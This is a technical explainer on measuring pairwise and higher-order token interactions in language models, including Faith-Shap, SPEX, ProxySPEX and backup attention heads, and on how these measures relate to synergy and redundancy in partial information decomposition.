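Faith-Banzhaf gives all 2ⁿ sets of tokens equal weight, and its pair coefficients are exactly the Banzhaf interaction indices. Faith-Shap gives a set of t tokens a weight proportional to (n − 1)/(C(n, t)·t·(n − t)), which is largest for very small and very large sets. It also requires an exact match on the empty and the full input, which is what makes its terms add up to the total. (These weights apply to outputs, so they don't conflict with the index's preference for middle-sized contexts.)

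With pairs included, the regression has exactly as many coefficients as a full matrix has runs. Ordinary least squares needs at least one mask per coefficient, so it takes at least as many runs as the matrix. The lasso is a regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many of them to zero. If only a few pairs matter, it can estimate the coefficients from fewer masks than there are coefficients.

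Tsai and colleagues tested this on 50 film-review texts of 15 words each, using BERT's score for positive sentiment as the output. Faith-Shap, estimated by regression, needed 887 runs on average to bring the mean squared error of its pair scores below 0.001, a typical error of about 0.03. To reach the same accuracy by sampling random orderings, the Shapley-Taylor index needed 2,781 runs and the Shapley index 3,960. Exact values would have taken 32,768 runs. The comparison shows that regression is an efficient estimator, but not whether Faith-Shap is the best index. A full-input matrix for 15 words takes 121 runs.

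In a review that began "I have Never forgot this movie", the pair "Never forgot" had the strongest interaction, at +0.82. A method that scores only single words would have to split that effect between two words that are often negative on their own.

### How SPEX searches without a list of pairs

For 1,000 tokens, even the lasso has to fit half a million pairwise coefficients, and many more if it includes triples. SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, avoids listing every candidate group of tokens. It assumes that only a few groups affect the output much, and that those groups are small.

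SPEX uses a Fourier transform for functions of on/off inputs. This writes the output as a sum with one term for each group of tokens S. The term is a coefficient F(S), multiplied by +1 if an even number of the group's tokens are present and by −1 if an odd number are. For a text of 1,000 words, at the setting Kang and colleagues used most, the search works as follows:

1. **Build the masks.** Give each word a random string of eight bits. There are 256 possible eight-bit strings, and each defines one mask, which keeps a word if the word's own string has an odd number of 1s in common with it. Do this with three independent sets of random strings.
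2. **Shift the masks.** Make 55 further versions of each mask. Each version switches a fixed set of words from present to ablated or the reverse. With the originals, this makes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs.
3. **Sort the coefficients into bins.** Apply the Fourier transform to each batch of 256 outputs. The result is 256 sums, or bins, and each of the 2ⁿ coefficients falls into one of them. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain exactly one large coefficient.
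4. **Identify the group.** Switching a set of words reverses the sign of F(S) if the set includes an odd number of words from S. The signs across the 55 shifts therefore spell out a code for the group.
5. **Subtract and repeat.** Remove the coefficient from every bin that contains it. This may leave another bin with only one large coefficient, which the decoder can then identify.

Small coefficients in the same bin can corrupt some of the signs in step 4, so Kang and colleagues take the shifts from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. At their setting, the basic decoder always succeeds if the number of words in the group plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. SPEX outputs a surrogate, a short formula that predicts the model's output for any mask.

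### What a Fourier coefficient on a pair measures

The definition of the coefficient for a pair is an average over all 2ⁿ masks, in which outputs count with a plus sign if both tokens or neither are present, and with a minus sign otherwise. For each context T, four of these masks combine into exactly Δij(T). Hence

4F({i, j}) = the average of Δij(T) over all contexts

This is the Banzhaf interaction index. The full-input score also depends on the coefficients of the larger groups that contain both tokens:

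Δij = 4 × Σ (−1)^|S| · F(S), summed over all groups S that contain i and j

For an output that requires all three of its tokens, F is 1/8 for each pair and −1/8 for the triple. The Banzhaf index of a pair is 4 × 1/8 = 1/2, while its full-input score is 4 × (1/8 + 1/8) = 1. If SPEX missed the triple, the surrogate would give 1/2 for both the index and the score. It is therefore safer to use SPEX to find promising pairs and then measure their full-input scores with the usual four runs.

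### Results on reviews and questions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. The first was sentiment in 160 film reviews, where the inputs were words and the output was the positive logit of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The other two were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP, whose questions require operations such as counting or adding over a paragraph. The inputs were sentences in HotpotQA and words in DROP, and the output for both was the per-token log-probability of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's original answer.

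Faithfulness was measured as the share of the variation in the model's outputs that a surrogate predicts on 10,000 new random masks. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting the average. The single-input methods were LIME, SHAP and Banzhaf values, which all give one score per word or sentence.

| Task and input length | SPEX | Best single-input method | Faith-Banzhaf with pairs |
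| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | too slow |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |

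In reviews of 32 to 63 words, adding pairs accounts for nearly all of the improvement over single words. In short HotpotQA inputs, pairs account for less of the improvement, and Faith-Banzhaf reached 0.84 only with groups of up to four sentences. Where other methods could run, they sometimes scored higher than SPEX. With 16 to 31 sentences, Faith-Banzhaf with triples scored 0.72 and SPEX scored 0.67.

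The perfect score on the shortest reviews is weak evidence, because the design calls for 16,128 masks and a review of 8 to 11 words has at most 2,048 different ones. For texts under about 265 words, SPEX at this setting takes more runs than the full matrix of pairs, though the matrix covers only one context and no groups larger than two.

In a sentence saying that the acting "never fails to impress", single-word methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, even though "fails" is negative on its own. SPEX identifies an interaction between the two words, which matches how a reader understands the double negative.

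On HotpotQA, the strongest interactions found by SPEX included more of the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer than those found by Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf. In one text of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations are a flat set, whereas SPEX reports logical interactions. The match suggests that SPEX finds the right sentences, but it can't show whether SPEX correctly describes how the model combines them.

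### ProxySPEX

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaced the code-based search with gradient-boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Using random masks, the trees learn to predict the model's output from which tokens are present. An exact calculation then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients. About 200 coefficients preserved nearly all of the trees' accuracy.

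Trees suit this task because strong interactions in language models tend to be hierarchical, meaning that a strong group usually contains strong smaller groups. Butler and colleagues tested this on 20 sentiment analysis examples and 20 image captioning examples. They removed one input at a time from each group with one of the largest coefficients, and the remaining group also had one of the largest coefficients more than 80% of the time. A tree can use this hierarchy by splitting on one token and then, within a branch, on the next.

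ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to reach the same faithfulness. Including the time to fit the trees, it was about three times as fast on reviews of 256 to 512 words with DistilBERT, and about five times as fast on captions with CLIP, a larger model that matches images with text. Across four datasets, it was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than a lasso with one coefficient per input. SPEX was often no more faithful than that lasso when given the same limited number of masks.

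The method does worse when the hierarchy is missing. In a simulation with ten random groups of five inputs and no smaller interactions, the trees performed poorly. OR pairs do not cause this problem, because each token has an effect in the random contexts where the other is absent. (The conversion table in *ProxySPEX* gives the Banzhaf interaction index as −2F for a group of any size. That is right for single tokens, but for pairs the factor is 4, as Kang and colleagues derive.)

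Thies and colleagues extend this approach with ProxySHAP, which computes the indices directly from the trees. It can then correct them by applying the random-mask average to the difference between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX and an older regression method. The correction removes bias but adds noise, so for pairs they recommend it only when there are fewer than 30 inputs or far more masks than inputs.

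### The standard error of a pair score

With a fixed fill, a model normally gives the same output each time apart from rounding, so the pair score Δij has no sampling error. Sampling error arises when the experimenter samples the fills or the model's answers. If each of the four outputs has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the variances sum to 4σ², so Δij has a standard error of 2σ.

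Suppose the experimenter averages each output over 25 samples that have a standard deviation of 0.5. Then σ is 0.1, the standard error of Δij is 0.2, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.4 on either side. A pair score of 0.3 would be compatible with zero. Halving the interval takes 100 samples. (If sampled fills are the only source of error, the intact run has none, and the standard error is √3σ.)

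Using the same sampled replacements across the runs can reduce the error without adding runs. Suppose one replacement for token i lowers the output by an extra 0.5, whether or not j is present. If the same replacement is used in both the single and the joint ablation, the extra 0.5 enters the pair score once with each sign and cancels, which it would not do with fresh draws. The experimenter should compute a complete pair score for each draw and take the standard error from the spread of these scores, because the errors in the runs are no longer independent.

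An error in a single ablation also affects every pair that includes that token. If the output with token i ablated is 0.2 too high, all of i's pair scores are 0.2 too low, so a stripe across the matrix may come from one noisy run. There are only n single ablations, so taking extra samples for them can prevent this with little extra compute.

A surrogate adds errors that more samples of the fill won't remove. Heidari and colleagues show that if each of its outputs is off by at most ε, a pair score can be off by up to 4ε. The surrogate's faithfulness gives a rough estimate of the typical error. At a faithfulness of 0.9, the standard deviation of the surrogate's errors is √0.1, or about 0.32, times that of the model's outputs. If the errors are independent, the error in a pair score computed from four surrogate outputs has a standard deviation of about 0.63 on the same scale. At a faithfulness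 of 0.71, the figure for the longest reviews, it is about 1.1. The score in a single context may therefore be mostly error, though an index that averages over many contexts can be much more accurate.

### Large entries by chance

If none of the 1,225 pairs in a 50-token text interacted and the errors were normal, about 61 would still have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, and the largest score would typically be about 3.4 standard errors from zero. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false positive below 5% by dividing 0.05 by the number of pairs, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 4.1 standard errors. For 1,000 tokens, the threshold is about 5.3. The correction remains valid when scores are computed from some of the same model runs, but it will miss weak interactions.

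When the runs have no sampling error, nearly every entry differs from zero, so a pair's score should be compared with those of ordinary pairs rather than tested with a confidence interval. Nearby tokens tend to interact more strongly than distant ones, so the controls for "never fails" should be random pairs of adjacent words from similar texts, preferably with similar drops when each word is ablated alone. An ordinary pair would score higher than all of 100 such controls about 1% of the time, provided the experimenter chose it before seeing the matrix. If the experimenter chose the pair because it was the largest entry in its matrix, it has to be compared with the largest entries in control matrices.

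Any method that draws random masks or fills should also be run with several seeds, the numbers that determine the draws. Tsai and colleagues averaged their efficiency results over 20 seeds. Agreement between seeds shows that the sample is large enough, but it doesn't rule out systematic error, because a surrogate that always misses the same kind of interaction will also give similar results across seeds.

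Testing the surrogate on new ablations can expose such an omission. The tests of SPEX and ProxySPEX use random masks that remove about half the input, so they provide little information about accuracy near the full text. For claims about full-input scores, the experimenter should hold out some double ablations, fit the surrogate without them, and compare its predictions with the sum of the two single-ablation drops. If this sum is already a nearly perfect prediction, high faithfulness is not evidence that the surrogate's pair terms are right.

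A directly measured matrix cannot be tested this way, because each double ablation determines its own entry, but it can be tested on triples. If only pairs interact, the drop from ablating three tokens equals the sum of their single drops minus their three pair scores. For an output that requires all three tokens, this predicts a drop of 0, but the true drop is 1, so the pair scores are incomplete.

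Researchers can also test an interaction by rewording the text. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley heads away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time. SPEX attributed this to an interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two instances of "trolley". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing only "trolley" with synonyms had little effect, but replacing all four words cut the failure rate to almost zero. Replacing four other words as a control would show whether the improvement depends on these four.

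## What a positive or negative entry can mean

Repeated runs and rewordings can show that an interaction is real, but not whether it is synergy or redundancy. Many researchers read a positive pair score as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* describes this convention as standard but rejects it. The convention works for AND and OR pairs that raise the output score, but it fails in simple sentiment cases.

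### Negation and interchangeable words

Suppose a classifier's output score is positive for praise and negative for criticism, and the four runs give these invented numbers for three pairs of words. "Only" means that we ablate the other word of the pair and keep the rest of the text.

| Pair | Both present | Only the first word | Only the second word | Neither | Δij |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
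| "not", "good" | −0.7 | −0.2 | +1.0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| "not", "bad" | +0.5 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0 | +1.7 |
| "dull", "boring" | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

"Not good" has a strongly negative pair score, but its words are not redundant, because the criticism appears only when both are present. The pair score is positive for "not bad", where "not" has the same function. The convention would therefore call "not good" redundant and "not bad" synergistic, although both are negations. "Dull" and "boring" are redundant, but their pair score is positive because both words lower the model's score, as with "horribly" and "bad".

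In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) found positive interactions of both kinds in one trained model, a DistilBERT they fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Their method, Integrated Hessians, uses gradients instead of ablations. It applies Integrated Gradients twice to measure how much the credit given to one word depends on another. For the product xy with a baseline of zero, it gives a quarter of the pair score, so the two scores have the same sign.

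The model classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. In a sentence with several negative adjectives about a film, the adjectives also had positive interactions with one another. Janizek and colleagues attribute this to saturation, since each adjective matters less when there are more of them. "Movie" had a negative interaction with every adjective. Because these words jointly lower the score, the adjectives are more plausibly redundant with one another and synergistic with "movie", although the signs taken at face value would mean the opposite.

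### Multiplying by the sign of the joint effect

The convention fails because it ignores the direction in which the pair moves the output. To include the direction, measure each change from the run with both tokens ablated. Let a be the change from restoring i alone, b the change from restoring j alone, and J the change from restoring both:

- a = f(x∖j) − f(x∖ij)
- b = f(x∖i) − f(x∖ij)
- J = f(x) − f(x∖ij)

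Substituting these into the formula for the pair score gives Δij = J − (a + b). Under synergy, J goes further in its own direction than a + b does, so Δij has the same sign as J. Multiplying by the sign of J therefore makes the result positive whichever way the pair moves the output:

oriented score = sign(J) · Δij

Orienting the score takes no extra runs because J is the joint drop. For "not good", J is −0.7, so the pair score changes from −1.5 to +1.5. "Not bad" keeps its +1.7, and the +1 for "dull" and "boring" becomes −1. AND and OR pairs that raise the output keep their signs. The oriented score stays the same if the experimenter scores the log-odds of "negative" instead of "positive", because that reverses the signs of both J and Δij.

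The same correction helps with an example that *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* uses against signed scores. Three inputs are random bits, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the fill is a random bit, ablating one or more inputs makes the average output 1/2. The full-input score of every pair is therefore f(x) − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2, which is +1/2 when the output is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0. The sign changes with the values of the bits, although the rule stays the same. J always has the same sign as the pair score here, so the oriented score is +1/2 in both cases.

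The correction becomes unreliable when J is close to zero. Suppose that "not good" scores +0.05 instead of −0.7, with the other three outputs unchanged. The pair score is −0.75, J is +0.05, and the oriented score is −0.75. If the phrase scores −0.05 instead, the pair score is −0.85 and the oriented score is +0.85. A difference of 0.1 in one output turns apparent redundancy into apparent synergy, even though the pair score hardly changes.

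If J is exactly zero, it has no direction to use. Janizek and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the exclusive or of two inputs. If its idealised output is 1 for either input alone and 0 for both or neither, the pair score is −2 and J is 0. Each input raises the output by itself but together they cancel, which neither "synergy" nor "redundancy" describes well.

It is therefore safer to orient a score only when J is clearly larger than its error. If each output has an independent error with standard deviation σ, J has a standard error of √2σ. With σ = 0.1, the standard error is about 0.14, so a J of 0.1 is too small to determine the direction. The sign of J should also be the same under every fill the experimenter tries.

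### Reading the four outputs together

A reliable oriented score can still be misleading. Suppose that "funny" alone raises the sentiment score by 1.0, "supposedly" alone has no effect, and "supposedly funny" raises it by 0.3. The oriented score is −0.7, which looks like redundancy, but "supposedly" weakens "funny" and cannot replace it.

Two tokens are redundant only if each alone moves the output in the direction of the joint effect. Checking this requires the four outputs, because the oriented score does not show it. In the following table of invented numbers, the score with neither token is 0.

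| Only i | Only j | Both | Δij | Oriented score | Pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | An effect only together |
| 0 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | i strengthens j, as in "very good" |
| 0 | +1.0 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | i weakens j, as in "supposedly funny" |
| −0.2 | +1.0 | −0.7 | −1.5 | +1.5 | i reverses j, as in "not good" |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | Interchangeable, raising the score |
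| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | Interchangeable, lowering the score |
| +3 | −2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Opposing evidence that doesn't quite add up |
| +1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | undefined | Each cancels the other |
| +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 | 0 | Additive |

Only two of the four rows with a negative oriented score show redundancy. The positive oriented scores also cover different patterns, since strengthening a word's effect and reversing it both count as synergy under the definition.

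Redundancy also has a maximum size. It can make the joint effect fall short of the sum of the two separate effects by at most the smaller of them, which happens when one token can completely replace the other and restoring the second adds nothing. A larger shortfall means the tokens also work against each other. Suppose two compliments raise the score by 1 each when alone but by only 0.4 together, perhaps because the model treats lavish praise as sarcasm. The shortfall is 1.6, and redundancy can explain at most 1 of it.

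### What a zero can hide

A pair score of zero means the two tokens' effects are additive on the scale used and in the context tested. The context can hide redundancy, for example when a third interchangeable token is present. Opposite effects can also cancel within the four runs.

Suppose that one part of a model adds 1 to the output if both tokens are present, and another part adds 1 if at least one is. The output is 2 with both tokens, 1 with either and 0 with neither, as if each token added 1. If a and b are 1 for a present token and 0 for an ablated one, the sum of the two parts is ab + (a + b − ab) = a + b. We therefore cannot detect the synergy or the redundancy in this case, even from all four outputs. If the first part adds 1.2 instead of 1, the pair score is only +0.2, although both effects are much larger. *Hierarchical Quantification of Synergy in Channels* (2015) describes a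 similar cancellation in interaction information.

Separating the two effects therefore takes more measurements or a further assumption. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* lists the ambiguity in defining redundancy as one of its limitations. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* instead measures each pair in many contexts. It takes the pair's highest positive score in any context as its synergy, and the absolute value of its most negative score as its redundancy. In GPT-2, the three pairs formed by the main name-copying heads averaged 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy.

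However, this method still treats a positive score as synergy within each context. If two heads each lower the output by 1 alone, and also lower it by 1 together, their pair score is +1. The method would therefore classify them as purely synergistic, even though they are redundant. Orienting the score in every context would correct this, except where the joint effect is close to zero.

Averaging over prompts can also hide strong interactions, because positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose the template "The film was not ___" is filled with "good" in half of the prompts and "bad" in the other half. With the scores from the first table, the average for "not" and the adjective is (−1.5 + 1.7)/2 = +0.1, so the matrix would show almost no interaction between them even though every prompt has a strong one. Averaging the oriented scores instead gives +1.6.

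### The same score from different computations

Even a clear case of redundancy in the outputs doesn't show how the model produces it. Consider an attention head whose output is the share of its attention that goes to evidence for an answer. Before normalization, two evidence tokens have a weight of 10 each and ten other tokens have a weight of 1 each. The evidence receives 20/30, or 0.67, of the attention. After deleting one evidence token it receives 10/20, or 0.5, and after deleting both it receives 0. The pair score is

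0.67 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.33

The interaction comes entirely from dividing each weight by the total, not from any comparison of the two tokens in the head. Replacing the tokens instead of deleting them makes little difference. If each replacement token has a weight of 1, the three shares are 0.67, 0.48 and 0, and the pair score is −0.29.

A different computation can produce the same four outputs. Suppose a detector adds 0.5 for each piece of evidence, up to a maximum of 0.67. Its outputs are also 0.67, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so its pair score is the same. The experimenter could tell the two apart by making the text longer. With 90 other tokens instead of ten, the attention head's pair score shrinks to about −0.02, while the detector's stays at −0.33.

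Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme version of the attention example in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. They ablate the attention scores, the raw numbers that softmax turns into weights. Ablating either of the two large scores moves all the attention to the other position, which also has a value of 1, so the output stays at 1. Ablating both moves the attention to the third position, and the output falls to 0. The pair score is −1, as for an OR pair.

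Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and report that it occurred in all the language models they tested. They also prove that the gradient of the output with respect to an attention score is nearly zero when all the positions with substantial weight contribute equally. The gradient is small because raising one score takes weight from positions that contribute just as much. A screen that uses these gradients to find important tokens could therefore miss both pieces of evidence, as single-token ablation can.

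Layer normalization, which transformers apply many times, can have a similar effect because it rescales the vector at each position to a standard size. A simplified version divides the vector by its length. Suppose that each of two tokens adds 3 in the direction that supports the answer, and the rest of the vector has length 4 and is at right angles to that direction. After normalization, the support is 6/√52 ≈ 0.83 with both tokens, 3/5 = 0.6 with one, and 0 with neither, so the pair score is about −0.37. The score is negative because ablating one token shortens the vector, so normalization enlarges the other token's contribution.

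### Backup components

A model can also have components that become active when others fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* studied such backup heads in GPT-2 small, ablating attention heads rather than tokens. Ablating the heads together reduced the margin between the two names by 1.30, while the drops from ablating each head alone added up to 0.67.

The result is clearer if we treat the main heads as one unit and the backups as another. Their separate drops were 0.28 and 0.30, so the pair score for the two groups is 0.28 + 0.30 − 1.30 = −0.72. Both groups support the correct name, so the negative score indicates redundancy in their outputs.

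The experimenters needed measurements inside the model, as well as the negative score, to show that one group was a backup for the other. When they removed the main heads, the backups' direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their original outputs, so that the backups could not respond, the margin fell by a further 0.57. As they scaled the main heads from full strength to zero, the average drop from ablating a backup head rose steadily from 0.047 to 0.104, while random heads showed no such rise.

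Layer normalization explained only a small part of the response. With its scaling factors fixed at their original values, the backups kept about 81% of the growth in their ablation effects. That 81% must have come from other changes in the model, at least on this task.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* also constructs a model in which the backup is inactive until the main component fails, then supplies what is missing. The output is 1 with both components, 1 with either and 0 with neither. A model with two always-active components whose sum is capped at 1 would give the same outputs. The pair score is −1 in both models, but the backup contributes to the intact prediction only in the second.

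Attention heads can be redundant even when the tokens they read are not. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", for example, the main heads and the backups both copy "Mary" from the same position. Ablating that token would leave both groups without a name to copy, so the backups could not compensate. Backups could make two tokens redundant if the main heads read one token and the backups read the other, but the experiment did not test this.

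### From a score to a claim

An entry in the matrix supports a claim about the model's outputs under specific interventions. In the invented "not good" example, when blank tokens replace the removed words and the rest of the review is unchanged, the score is −0.7 with both words, +1.0 with only "good", −0.2 with only "not", and 0 with neither. If the measurements are accurate, this claim is true regardless of how the model computed the scores.

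An interaction may not reflect the meaning of the words. Janizek and colleagues also tested a convolutional network, an older and simpler design, on "this movie was not bad". The network called the sentence negative with 97.6% confidence, and most of its interactions were negative, including those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". These interactions help explain the network's mistake but are a poor guide to the sentence's meaning.

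Claims about mechanism need interventions inside the model, such as holding the backup heads at their original outputs. Saying that the model "uses" two tokens redundantly is also risky, because the pair score may depend on a component that contributes nothing until one of the tokens is missing. A safer description is that either token is enough to keep the prediction, but removing both changes it.

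## How this differs from synergy and redundancy in information theory

Interaction information describes many cases and the pair score only one, so the two can give opposite answers about the same simple function.

### Mutual information and interaction information

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable's value is, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information I(A;C) is how much learning A reduces uncertainty about C, on average.

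Suppose A and B are fair, independent bits, and C is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. C is 1 in a quarter of cases, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. If A is 0, C must be 0, and if A is 1, C is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Learning A therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty about C on average, so I(A;C) is 0.311 bits, and I(B;C) is the same. A and B together determine C, so I(A,B;C) is 0.811 bits.

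These three amounts give the interaction information:

I(A,B;C) − I(A;C) − I(B;C)

Here it is 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 = +0.189 bits. With this formula a positive value means synergy, but some authors reverse the sign. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016), for example, describes co-information as redundancy minus synergy.

The same quantity equals I(A;B|C) − I(A;B), the change in the dependence between A and B once C is known. In an example from Jakulin and Bratko, employment and crime are only weakly related, but among people with a new sports car, being unemployed is a much stronger sign of crime. The value is the same whichever of the three variables is used as C. A pair score lacks this symmetry because it requires a function from the tokens to the output.

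If A and B are independent, I(A;B) is zero. Since I(A;B|C) is never negative, interaction information can't be negative in that case. It can therefore indicate redundancy only when the inputs are dependent.

Biologists use such measures to describe populations. Henderson, Nagano and colleagues (2024) applied a variant to T-cell receptors, immune proteins with two chains, in *Limits on Inferring T-cell Specificity from Partial Information*. One chain gave about 12 bits of information about which viral fragment a receptor recognises, the other gave about 19, and the two together gave about 4 bits more than their sum. These figures don't predict the effect of altering one chain of a particular receptor.

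### Separating synergy from redundancy

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed partial information decomposition, which splits the information that A and B give about C into four parts. The redundant part R is available from either input, the unique parts U(A) and U(B) from only one of them, and the synergistic part S only from both together. The parts satisfy three equations:

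- I(A;C) = R + U(A)
- I(B;C) = R + U(B)
- I(A,B;C) = R + U(A) + U(B) + S

Subtracting the first two equations from the third leaves S − R, so interaction information gives only the difference between synergy and redundancy. It is zero in a case Williams and Beer construct with half a bit of each. With three inputs, even the sign is ambiguous, because the corresponding formula gives +1 bit both for a three-way exclusive or, which is purely synergistic, and for three copies of the output, which are purely redundant.

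The data determine the left-hand sides, but three equations are not enough to solve for four unknowns. Finn and Lizier point out in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) that the framework provides a structure for the parts without determining their values. Researchers therefore have to define one of the parts, usually redundancy.

Williams and Beer calculate redundancy by taking the smaller of the amounts of information that A and B give about each value of C, then averaging over the values. In the AND example the two amounts are always equal, so the redundancy is 0.311 bits, the unique parts are zero, and the synergy is 0.5 bits. Other definitions give different results. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure by Goodwell and Kumar that assigns no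 redundancy to uncorrelated inputs. Each input then has 0.311 bits of unique information and the synergy is 0.189 bits, but S − R is 0.189 bits under both definitions.

Much of the dispute concerns an even simpler case, in which C is the pair (A, B) and the two bits are independent. Williams and Beer's definition gives one bit of redundancy. Harder and colleagues objected that A and B provide the same amount of information but about different things, and required the redundancy in such a copy to equal the mutual information between A and B, which is zero here. Defenders of nonzero redundancy reply that the four values of C could just as well be called 1, 2, 3 and 4. After that renaming, C no longer has one half from A and another from B.

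Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. The disagreement is partly unavoidable because several desirable requirements contradict one another. Rauh and colleagues proved in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) that no measure can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms and Harder's requirement while keeping every part non-negative. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) finds that even weaker requirements conflict whenever there are at least three inputs. These requirements are that no part is negative, that renaming values changes nothing, and that independent inputs have no redundancy about a copy of themselves. Some researchers, including Finn and Lizier, accept negative parts and interpret them as misinformation.

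Even with an agreed definition, a full decomposition would be impossible for most sentences. Williams and Beer note that eight inputs and one output already give more than 5 × 10²² parts.

### The same functions under both measures

The table below compares the two measures on simple functions of A and B. The pair score Δ is measured at the input (1,1), with 0 as the fill. A and B are fair bits in every row, and they are independent except in the last row, where B is a copy of A.

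| Function | Output at (1,1), (0,1), (1,0), (0,0) | Δ at (1,1) | I(A,B;C) | I(A;C) and I(B;C), each | Interaction information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | +0.19 |
| OR | 1, 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | +0.19 |
| XOR (exclusive or) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Sum, independent bits | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Sum, identical copies | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

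AND and OR have the same interaction information because swapping 0 and 1 in both inputs and the output turns OR into AND, and mutual information doesn't depend on how the values are labeled. The pair score depends on the input where it is measured. At (1,1), either bit alone is enough for OR to output 1. At (0,0), with 1 as the fill, OR outputs 0 only if both bits are kept. The pair score there is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which is synergy because the two zeros jointly lower the output. Interaction information covers all four inputs, including those where OR behaves like AND.

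For XOR, Δ is negative because the two bits cancel each other at (1,1). Interaction information is positive because knowing only one bit doesn't help predict the output. The signs differ because ablation sets a bit to 0, which is different from leaving it unknown.

The last two rows use the same additive function, so Δ is zero at every input, but the interaction information changes sign with the distribution. It is positive when the bits are independent, because learning the sum makes them dependent (if the sum is 1, they must differ). It is negative when the bits are copies, because either one reveals the sum and the second adds no information. An ablation that sets one copy to 0 and leaves the other at 1 creates an input that never occurs in the data.

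### Interaction information as an average pair score

The two measures are more closely related than the table suggests. Let the output score be the base-2 logarithm of the probability of the value that C actually took. Ablate an input by treating it as unknown, so that the probability is an average over the values it could have had given the input that remains. The pair score is then

log p(c|a,b) − log p(c|a) − log p(c|b) + log p(c)

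The average of this score over all cases equals the interaction information. For AND, the score is 0 at (1,1), about +0.585 at (0,1) and (1,0), and −0.415 at (0,0), which averages to +0.189. The two measures therefore differ in their output score, their fill, and whether they average over inputs. For the two copies, the new fill restores the missing bit from the other copy, so the score is −1 at both inputs that occur. Resampling "Hong" or "Kong" to fit its neighbour made that pair's score negative for the same reason.

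Which calculation is useful depends on the question. A pair score measures what the model would do if two particular words were missing, given the chosen fill, which may be what someone editing a prompt wants to know. Finding out whether two fields in a thousand completed forms carry the same information about the model's decision requires interaction information or a decomposition, along with a distribution of forms.

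### Variance and covariance in InstaSHAP

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, distinguish synergy from redundancy by how a pair's interaction term varies with the model's output over a whole dataset. They ablate an input by averaging the model's output over the values the input could have had given the remaining inputs. The interaction term is the pair's empty-context score under this ablation. The inputs interact if the term's variance over the data is positive. The interaction is a synergy if the term's covariance with the output is also positive, and a redundancy if the covariance is negative.

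For the sum of two copies, the term is 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −1 when both bits are 1, and +1 when both are 0. V is 1, and C is −1 because the term is low when the output is high, so the method finds redundancy. When the inputs are independent, C always equals V. AND and OR then have V = C = 1/16 and count as synergy, as they do under interaction information. The covariance is also a net figure, and Enouen and Liu acknowledge that it can mix synergistic and redundant effects.

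They argue that neither Shapley values nor Faith-Shap, the index of Tsai and colleagues, can distinguish the two kinds of interaction. This is true of single-input Shapley values, which divide every interaction among the inputs, but the claim is too broad for Faith-Shap. Under their own theorem, the pairwise version of Faith-Shap can recover the pair terms when no larger groups interact, and those terms could then be compared with the output over the dataset. The comparison requires pair terms from many inputs because C is not defined for a single input.

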